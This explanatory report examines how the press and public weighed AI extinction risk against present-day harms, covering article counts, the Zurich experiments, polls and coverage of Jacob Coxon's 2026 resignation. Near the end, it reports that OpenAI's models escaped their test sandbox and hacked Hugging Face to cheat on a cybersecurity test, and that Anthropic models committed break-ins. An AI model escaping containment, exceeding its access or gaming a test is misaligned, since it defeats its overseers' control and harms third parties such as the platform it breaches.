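Harms to society, mainly lost jobs and deception, appeared in 50.6% of the 16,312 articles. Legal and rights-related harms appeared in 32.9%, including privacy in 13.6% and discrimination in 13.0%. Cognitive harms, such as relying too much on AI, appeared in 14.2%, unsafe content in 8.3%, existential risk in 7.2% and environmental damage in 1.9%. The figures add up to more than 100% because one article can report several harms.

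Discrimination appeared in nearly twice as many articles as extinction, which appeared in nearly four times as many as environmental damage. People worried about pollution from data centres therefore have more reason to complain about the balance of coverage than people worried about discrimination, though the count can't show that extinction stories caused the imbalance.

Existential risk got the most attention in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0% each, compared with 6.7% in North America and less in Africa. Outlets rated as right-wing mentioned it more often than left-wing ones (9.1% compared with 6.8%). The 23.1% figure for right-wing outlets in Oceania is weak evidence because the sample contained very few articles from them. The percentages Allaham and colleagues give for these outlets are consistent with as few as 13 articles.

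The classification is also less precise than the reported percentages imply. In the hand-sorted sample, GPT-4o recognised 36 of the 38 existential harms but wrongly labelled about 12 other harms as existential, so 7.2% may be too high. The instructions in the appendix define existential threats, presumably by mistake, as unequal access to AI. The same sample contained 37 cases of discrimination or bias, nearly the same as the number of existential harms. GPT-4o may have used the discrimination label more freely than the researchers did, or the similar counts in the sample may be due to chance.

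Some of the harms that AI ethics researchers care about most are hard to find in the results. Concentration of power, one of Timnit Gebru's main concerns, is not among the six categories because GPT-4o recognised only 27% of the cases. Harms to people who label data or moderate content for AI companies have no separate category.

Allaham and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only free articles in English and none from Latin America. They add that a colonial legacy may affect how English-language outlets in the Global South report on AI. Of the articles they downloaded, 43% came from the United States. They conclude that the press was more concerned with tangible present harms than with superintelligence. Their figures for discrimination and privacy fit this conclusion, but the figure for jobs fits it less well because many of those stories were also about what AI might do later.

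### Six countries, left and right

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used the same database and dates to compare six countries. They found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles, 64% of them American. This time they used the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. They sorted 300 harms by hand to check GPT-4o's sorting, which had an average accuracy score of 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.60 across all the categories in the 27-country study. The table gives the percentage of articles that reported each kind of harm, with the six countries combined in the last column.

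| Harm | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 | 36 |
| Malicious use | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 | 20 |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 | 19 |
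| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 | 15 |
| Over-reliance and loss of autonomy | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

The table has no separate row for extinction. Stories about it fall mostly under system safety, which also covers chatbots that make mistakes and programs whose decisions nobody can explain, so the 19% in that row is not a count of extinction stories. Within this category, left-wing outlets in the United States wrote mainly about unreliable systems, while right-wing outlets wrote about AI that might "annihilate humankind".

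Articles about discrimination varied just as much. This category appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing American outlets and 24.9% from left-wing ones, but the two groups covered different issues. Right-wing outlets complained about a Google system that drew America's founding fathers as people of colour, and about chatbots that favoured leftists. Left-wing outlets covered mortgage algorithms that discriminated against Black and other minority applicants, and the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff. A rise in coverage of discrimination could therefore consist of stories about issues other than those Joy Buolamwini campaigns on.

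Right-wing outlets also reported malicious use more often than left-wing ones (43.1% compared with 36.2%) and social, economic and environmental harm less often (25.7% compared with 36.7%). The two groups reported misinformation almost equally often.

Allaham and colleagues also compared the news with the papers behind the MIT repository. Malicious use ranked third among the papers, 71% of which mention it, and second in the news. Misinformation ranked last of the seven categories among the papers, at 46%, and fifth in the news. Allaham and colleagues conclude that the press focuses more than researchers do on tangible harm to society. Only the rankings are comparable, because a paper listing AI's risks will mention most of them, while a news story usually has room for one or two.

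The researchers state much the same limits as for the 27-country study. They add that they lacked the local expertise to explain the national differences, and that six countries can't represent their regions. Israel and South Africa each supplied fewer than 300 articles. The two studies have the same authors and database, and probably many of the same articles, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

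### Other counts

The newest count, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, October 2026), used language models to infer the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The North American stories were more often about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias than those from the other regions. Exploitation, greed and bias are closer to Gebru's concerns than to Eliezer Yudkowsky's.

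Piper and Pearman estimate that 33% of North American news articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of a comparison group of articles about other subjects. After they adjusted for this general negativity, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. They did not count extinction separately, and the articles they studied end on 9 September 2024, two years before Jacob Coxon resigned.

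*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American daily newspapers, also found that coverage emphasised everyday uses and current effects more than speculative futures.

Warnings became more common after ChatGPT's release. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) found language associated with danger in 37.7% of articles before the release and 44.8% afterwards. Language of warning in particular roughly tripled. They also noticed more references to "AI risks" that didn't explain what the risks were, and these could refer to either kind of harm.

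*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) does separate long-term from short-term risks in its analysis of 74 opinion pieces about AI from Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Eleven pieces argued about long-term (hypothetical or existential) risks, 31 argued about short-term risks, and 32 did not make risk part of their main argument. Both kinds of risk article became more common after ChatGPT, but the short-term ones increased more.

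Two of those pieces suggest how extinction stories might even lead to coverage of present-day harms. On 18 February 2023, Göteborgs-Posten published an article accusing AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity. Six days later it published one whose title means "Scare talk about AI hides the real problems". One of its authors also worked on the Swedish study and had a colleague code the article. An editor who runs a frightening article has a reason to run a reply, which may cover the harms the first article left out.

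### Who gets quoted

Counts of topics don't show who gets to describe the harm. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called industry figures "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". She doesn't say how many articles she read, and a study of one newspaper over three months can't describe the whole press.

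Older studies of other outlets had similar findings. The Reuters Institute's 2018 study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, covers eight months of reporting in six British outlets. A third of articles relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics, and nearly 60% were about new products and other industry announcements. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović, 2022) cites studies of the German and British press in which only 4% of articles quoted anyone from civil society.

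This imbalance existed years before the open letters of 2023, so fear of extinction can't have created it. Reporters who cover AI as a business story will call companies first, whatever the subject. But this habit does affect which of the people who fear extinction we hear from. In Sweden, none of the 11 articles on long-term risk came from a politician or a campaign group. Academics wrote eight of them, including four by one mathematician. None of the articles by academic computer scientists were about long-term risk.

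### Losing share and losing coverage

The number of articles about AI harms other than extinction can grow even as their share of coverage falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the press publishes 100 articles about AI harms in one month, 5 about extinction and 95 about other harms. A few months later it publishes 300 in a month, 50 about extinction and 250 about other harms. Extinction's share has risen from 5% to 17%, and the share for other harms has fallen from 95% to 83%, but the press is publishing 155 more articles a month about those other harms.

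Other harms now get a smaller share of the coverage, as a critic could point out, but more than twice as much coverage in total, as a believer could reply. Which point is better depends on whether space or reading time is limited. A website can publish more articles, but an evening news programme can't run longer, and someone who reads ten articles about AI a month will now read about eight on other harms instead of nine or ten.

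Neither comparison shows how extinction stories affected coverage of other harms. If the other harms would have reached 250 articles without the extinction stories, those stories made no difference to the total. If they would have reached 285, the extinction stories displaced 35 articles, even though coverage of the other harms grew. If they would have reached only 200, the extinction stories increased that coverage. To find out which is true, a researcher would need something like two similar newspapers, only one of which covered extinction heavily.

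Counts also treat every article alike. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, published on the conservative site NewsBusters, Bonilla (2026) complained that two American networks had led their news with fear of an AI apocalypse. Each broadcast would count the same as a short piece at the bottom of a website. Headlines matter too, since many people read nothing else. If an article had a headline about killer machines but discussed bias in its tenth paragraph, the 27-country study would have counted it under both harms. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes a study of British headlines from early 2023, which found that they were often sensational and tended to focus on warnings. In the same article, Nicholas Diakopoulos, who co-wrote both of the large counts, complains of a "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding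 of AI.

An average over 34 months can also hide a short burst of coverage. If the 16,312 articles had been spread evenly, at about 480 a month, extinction could have appeared in 40% of one month's articles and raised the overall figure only from about 6.2% to 7.2%. Attention does seem to rise and fall. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy assumed in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that the subject had faded. By September, after Coxon's post, *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (Kurtz, 2026) described a flood of coverage.

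### What follows for the press form of the claim

Extinction did not dominate news about AI's harms from January 2022 to October 2024, at least in free national outlets in English. Even if GPT-4o had missed half of the articles about extinction, their true share would have been only about 14%, well behind harms to society. Extinction stories could still have taken some coverage away from other harms, most plausibly during the few weeks in 2023 when the open letters appeared, but neither of the large counts gives the monthly results needed to test this.

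None of these counts covers autumn 2026, so it would be a mistake to apply the 7.2% to that period. The press may have reported on extinction far more heavily that September than in any month of the earlier period. Researchers could find out by counting articles, headlines and lead stories separately for each week from August. They could also check whether reporting on wrongful arrests or biased hiring software fell when Coxon was in the news.

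## The Zurich experiments on whether extinction headlines distract the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how extinction stories affect readers, which counts of articles can't show. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed some participants headlines about AI catastrophe, then asked about harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their ratings of the other harms. This is the best evidence so far on whether extinction stories distract the public from those harms, though it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title.

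### Five headlines and a control group

Each study had four groups. One read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Another read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same tone.

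Hoes and Gilardi ran the first study in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research, and the samples were balanced by gender and political views. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses beforehand so that they couldn't choose them afterwards to fit the results.

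In Study 1, participants rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various harms, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. They came to suspect that it mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures. The researchers also recorded other responses, such as whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI, but the article focuses on these three measures.

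### What the headlines changed

People who read the extinction headlines rated AI's capacity to cause existential harm higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, enough to produce three or four false positives at the usual 5% threshold, so they also give p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

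| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
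| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly different from zero after the adjustment. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more willing to believe that AI could cause other kinds of harm.

The exception is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which is not quite statistically significant at the 5% level after adjustment. People who had just read about the end of humanity may have thought a biased hiring program mattered less.

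Hoes and Gilardi ran Study 3 partly to replicate their earlier results, and this one did not replicate. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which is small on a ten-point scale. But the studies differed in ways that might matter. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated only one statement about immediate harm, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them.

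### No detectable fall and no fall

An experiment can find no fall in concern either because there was none or because the fall was too small for it to detect.

Study 3's figures imply 95% confidence intervals of about −0.18 to +0.40 points for impact and −0.18 to +0.32 for likelihood. A fall of 0.18 points in either would therefore be consistent with the data. Such a fall isn't obviously negligible, because the headlines raised the perceived capability of AI to cause existential harm by only 0.31 points on the same ten-point scale.

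To rule out a fall that matters, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a fall they could ignore, and then show that the interval excludes any larger one. Study 3 just passes this test on both measures if falls smaller than 0.2 points can be ignored, but not if a fall of 0.1 would matter.

The experiments do rule out a cruder version of the distraction claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry, so fear of extinction leaves less for other harms. If that were true, the 0.25-point rise in the existential rating in Study 3 should have come with a similar fall in the rating of immediate harms. Instead, that rating rose by 0.12 points, with an interval from about 0.02 to 0.22.

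The title says that extinction stories "do not distract", but in the article Hoes and Gilardi write more cautiously that they "do not find consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes is also cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

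Gilardi is less careful there when he says that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. But AI already makes biased decisions, so almost anyone should rate that harm as more likely, presumably including people who believe in the existential risk, such as Evan Hubinger.

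Participants gave existential and immediate harms similar ratings for impact. This is odd if they took the existential statements literally, but someone who has already given misinformation a nine can rate extinction only one point higher.

Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, and people who sign up for it may worry about different things from people who don't. That makes the participants a poor guide to what the whole public fears most. It matters less for measuring the effect of the headlines, because the control group was recruited the same way.

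### What five headlines can't test

Participants in the control group saw no headlines during the experiment, but they could have read about the open letters, Hinton's resignation and the Bletchley summit in 2023. The experiments therefore measure the effect of five more headlines on people who may already have seen dozens. If a year of coverage had made the public less concerned about discrimination, the control group would be less concerned too, and comparing the groups would not show the change.

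The ratings also let participants give both extinction and bias a ten, whereas newspapers and governments have to choose which to prioritize. Hoes and Gilardi did not study editors, donors or legislators, so a critic who thinks ministers were distracted can accept all their results.

When the paper came out, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who writes about exaggerated claims for AI, said that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi had studied, from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy. He thought the feared harm to coalitions had not happened either, since the AI safety and AI ethics communities had often benefited from each other's efforts, beginning with President Biden's executive order.

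### Searches, followers and grants

A year and a half before the paper appeared, an AI governance researcher looked for signs of distraction outside the laboratory. The researcher, who admitted to working closer to the safety community than to the ethics community, thought both sides were making confident claims without checking them.

One check used Google searches from January 2022 onwards. The researcher estimated how searches for 14 subjects, people and organisations changed when interest in existential risk rose, after accounting for general interest in AI. For ten of the 14, the effect could have been zero. Searches rose for the linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", and for Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, a moderate amount. The researcher's summary mentions copyright as a possible exception, but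 searches for "AI ethics" also fell, by about 0.1 standard deviations, and the interval for that estimate excludes zero.

These estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else affected both kinds of search. A lawsuit or a new chatbot could easily have done so, and the researcher concedes that the assumption is false. People also search for many reasons, so a search for Bender could come from an admirer or from someone who had just read an attack on her.

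The researcher also counted Twitter followers and found that well-known critics gained them at least as fast during the extinction headlines of spring 2023 as before. Meredith Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan had sudden jumps. A possible explanation for the jumps is that reporters writing about extinction wanted someone to disagree with it.

The evidence on grants is more concrete. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the open letters, it gave another $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. It also renewed its support for Gebru's institute, giving $1.1 million over two years after an earlier $1 million over three. The MacArthur Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over two years in 2021, and the researcher's list includes no renewal by late 2023. Foundations take months to decide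 on grants, so some of these decisions may predate the letters. But Ford's larger grant shows that the fear of extinction clearly did not deprive the Algorithmic Justice League of funding.

### The message test

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked what would make people act. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and say openly that they want to get the public to demand rules that reduce AI risk. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

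Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. The advantage over the Zurich ratings is that respondents can't call everything important. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

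The test does not show that present-day harms in general persuade people better than extinction. Respondents also often picked inequality and mental health as least compelling. One message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score, and with only three messages per theme, one badly written sentence can change a result. The test had no separate theme for surveillance or for the people who label data for AI companies.

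The campaigners, Trippenbach and colleagues, believe that the existential risk is real, but they tell readers to talk about jobs and children because they think the public can't easily engage with extinction. They had argued for this at length on psychological grounds before they presented the test, so it would have been awkward for them if the extinction message had done best.

If safety campaigners take this advice, they will give more publicity to some present-day harms, which a union might welcome. But they would choose those harms for their ability to mobilise voters, so the advice would help a content moderator in Nairobi only if her story also tested well with Americans. Someone who signed a petition about jobs might also be surprised to learn that its organisers mainly wanted to prevent the creation of a superintelligence.

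Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. This suggests that a concrete present-day harm did more to interest people in regulation than years of warnings about extinction. It is also a reason to doubt that those warnings had been drawing attention away from regulation.

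### What pollsters ask about extinction

Politico published a poll on 16 September 2026, eight days after Jacob Coxon resigned. The firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). About 17% called this "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%.

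Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The headline's "terrified" is an exaggeration, because the survey answers describe how large people think the risk is, and only 37% chose one of the two strongest answers. When YouGov (2026) let people that spring choose words for their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 23% chose "scared".

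Other pollsters ask how concerned people are, and their results depend heavily on the wording. The table compares questions from YouGov (2023), Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | What people said they were concerned about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 19% very, 27% somewhat |
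| Verasight, July–August 2025 | "AI dominating humans" | 41% extremely or very, 28% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

The 46% and 73% figures, from three years apart, come from differently worded questions, so they don't show that concern rose by that much. AI could dominate people without killing them, and "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker phrase than "will cause the end". The total also depends on whether we count people who are "somewhat" concerned, without whom Verasight's 69% falls to 41%.

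Even a perfectly worded question about concern can't measure a person's p(doom). Someone might be very concerned because they expect extinction, or because they think it unlikely but find the prospect unbearable. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the Quinnipiac result to mean that 73% believe there is a risk. That is a fair reading, but the result doesn't show that they think extinction is probable.

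How pollsters find people matters too. Roser excludes polls that anyone can sign up for, but trusts Quinnipiac because it calls randomly generated phone numbers. One opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked the same question of a panel it had recruited at random, the figure was 3%.

### Extinction compared with other fears

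We can't tell from separate polls which harm people fear most. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about human survival, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years, but the first question is about concern and the second is about expectations. People who expect job losses don't necessarily fear for their own jobs. In YouGov's spring survey, 64% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, while 36% of workers were concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or pay cut.

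YouGov offers a better comparison. It asked Americans about the effects of technology in general and found that 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. People might answer differently about AI alone, but the gap is so wide that extinction would probably still come last of the five.

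Quinnipiac also asked which concerned people more, and 52% said people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said AI agents doing so on their own. The 52% doesn't show that people care more about present-day harms, as critics of the extinction story might claim, because that answer also covers a terrorist who uses AI to make a virus. It does suggest that the takeover scenario, which gets most of the attention in arguments about existential risk, is not the one that worries most Americans.

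Low rankings do not imply that one fear drives out another. Hoes and Gilardi found that ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate factors, so people don't just have one general dislike of AI. Separate fears can still rise together, and polling by political group hints that they do. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with that worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If fear of extinction displaced other fears, liberals should have become relatively less worried about other AI risks. But a Pew report that Roser cites found that Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its effect on jobs.

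That comparison is between groups, so the liberals who fear extinction might not be the Democrats who fear for jobs. To find out, a pollster would have to publish how the same people answered both questions or, better, ask them again a year later.

The autumn of 2026 provided a rough test of whether heavier exposure than five headlines would distract the public. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after weeks of talk about extinction, 53% did. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), which covers Pew's October survey of 5,273 adults, reports a sharp rise, driven by young adults, in the share who expect AI to harm the environment and schools over the next 20 years. Nobody knows what these figures would have been if Coxon had resigned quietly, but the public doesn't seem to have stopped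 thinking about everyday harms.

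## September 2026: how the press reported Jacob Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who is 27 and British, had worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Within hours, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed and put his p(doom) at more than 10%. Journalists then had to explain that number to readers who had never seen one like it, and decide who was qualified to comment on it.

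### From one thread to a magazine feature

Coxon had planned for attention, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted his thread. Revkin (2026) copied the thread into a newsletter, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, the same evening. The Next Web published Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) early the next morning, 9 September. Later that day, TIME published an interview, Booth's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which The Bhutanese reprinted. The Associated Press (AP) sent out Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). By 15 September, TIME had also published a feature on the wider alarm in the industry, Perrigo's *The AI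 Tipping Point* (2026).

Geoffrey Hinton appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September. Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" and that the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered "Wow. Oh my god." Hinton had already given his own estimate of 10% to 20%, though viewers may have taken his comment as independent confirmation.

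More support came from inside Anthropic. Samuel Marks, who works on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he added that senior employees were generally the most concerned. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The blogger paddo quotes this remark in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) and points out that Amodei also published a plan to keep building.

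Booth counted more than 90 million views of the posts in under 24 hours. That evening the figure was over 115 million, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, an Axios interview (Mills, 2026). A day later it was over 150 million, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, a Fortune column (Forlini, 2026), and on 13 September paddo put it at 169 million. About two-thirds of that total came in the first day.

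Huamani wrote that the posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight", but that figure is a count of views, and one person can account for several. A view also does not mean that the person agreed with Coxon or read past the first line.

### Five reports compared

People who read only one article that week could have learned very different things, depending on the article. The table compares the AP story, the TIME and Axios interviews, Forlini's column and the Axios explainer *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

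| Report | People quoted | Hubinger's estimate | Present-day harms mentioned | How it describes Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huamani, AP | Coxon, Anthropic | Absent | Break-ins by AI models | An Anthropic researcher |
| Booth, TIME | Coxon, Hubinger, journalist Taylor Lorenz | Quoted without explanation | Break-in at Hugging Face | Someone who helped build what he now fears |
| Mills, Axios | Coxon | Absent | "Cyber incidents" | A whistleblower |
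| Axios explainer | Coxon, Hubinger, Paul Christiano of OpenAI's board | Explained at length | Jobs, power bills, data centres | An Anthropic researcher |
| Forlini, Fortune | Coxon, Hubinger, Lorenz, Ian Krietzberg of Puck News | Quoted without explanation | Break-in at Hugging Face, jobs, data centres | A credible insider who is too vague |

None of the five quotes a scientist from outside the AI companies on whether Coxon's argument is sound. A later version of the AP story, which Fortune (2026) carried, adds a comment from the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, who wanted "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety. PBS invited a Wall Street Journal reporter to explain the news. A reporter can describe what Coxon said and how Washington reacted, but viewers also needed someone who could explain why a machine might or might not resist its makers.

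The five reports don't mention biased algorithms, wrongful arrests or surveillance. Two bring up jobs and data centres, but mainly to explain the public's mood. In July, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models at about the same time. Although these break-ins had already happened, reporters treated them as evidence about the future, and none of the five reports quoted anyone at Hugging Face about what harm the intrusion had done.

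Five articles are too few to represent the coverage as a whole, but they show that a reader could follow the story through several respectable outlets without coming across anyone whom AI had harmed.

The Axios explainer handled the probability best. It notes that a p(doom) of 10% can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty" inside a laboratory, but that almost nobody outside would accept such a risk from a plane or a drug. It asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison explains why people were frightened, but it also makes the figure seem firmer than it is, because engineers can estimate crash risk from millions of past flights and there is no such record for AI extinction.

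Small changes of wording mattered too. Coxon had written that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huamani wrote that "some" of those people believe it could "threaten human life". Adding "some" was an improvement. Coxon can't have meant everyone who builds AI, because he told Booth that many people at OpenAI were there only for the money or "haven't really thought about the stakes". But "threaten human life" was too mild, because it also describes dangers to only a few people. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) misstated Coxon's complaint in its title. His complaint was that the companies understood the risks and went ahead anyway.

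### Whistleblower or doomlord

Reporters gave Coxon very different labels. Axios called him a "whistleblower", as did *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), an article from Megyn Kelly's show. Gizmodo called him a "doomlord", and The Information called him a "doomsayer" in *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*.

"Whistleblower" is misleading because a whistleblower reveals wrongdoing that an organisation has kept hidden. Krietzberg objected that Coxon was "not revealing non-public information" about either company, and Mills's interview supports him despite its headline. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". Calling him a whistleblower makes this forecast sound like a disclosure. "Doomlord" makes his warning easier to dismiss,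 since few readers will expect a careful argument from someone called that. Coxon told Booth that even "doomer" was "kind of insane" when the heads of the companies had signed a statement about extinction.

Stanciuc reported Coxon's argument more carefully. In her account, he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He thought researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also said that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. In 2023, Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had said something similar about unelected tech leaders. An interviewer could have asked Coxon about this common ground, but none of the five reports in the table mentions it.

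Forlini's main complaint was that Coxon never said what anyone should do. This is only partly fair. The day before, Coxon had told Booth that the leading companies should at least agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. According to the article from Kelly's show, he also raised the possibility of a temporary ban on more capable models if companies and governments couldn't agree to slow down. Neither proposal came with a draft law, but the column did not mention that he had made any.

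The reporting on Coxon's shares was also incomplete. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have become his to keep, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Forlini praised him for "putting his money where his mouth is", and Gizmodo also wrote that he wouldn't profit if his statements raised Anthropic's value. But Mills had also reported that Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public too. Neither Forlini nor Gizmodo mentioned his OpenAI shares.

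Giving up the Anthropic shares probably cost Coxon a lot of money, which counts in favour of his sincerity. The OpenAI shares don't show that he was insincere, since nobody knows whether a warning like his would raise or lower their price. Still, anyone who treated one of these holdings as evidence of his character should have told readers about both.

### Why this warning spread

Several better-known people had given similar warnings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warned that "the world is in peril", and his post got about a million views in 48 hours. Coxon's post got over 150 million in slightly less time.

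Coxon told WIRED that the attention his resignation received was "basically a question of timing" after the summer's break-ins. These gave the public a real example of AI systems getting past the limits people had set. But the break-ins can't be the whole explanation, because an open letter signed in July, after the escape of OpenAI's models, made much less of an impression than his resignation. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter, which asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

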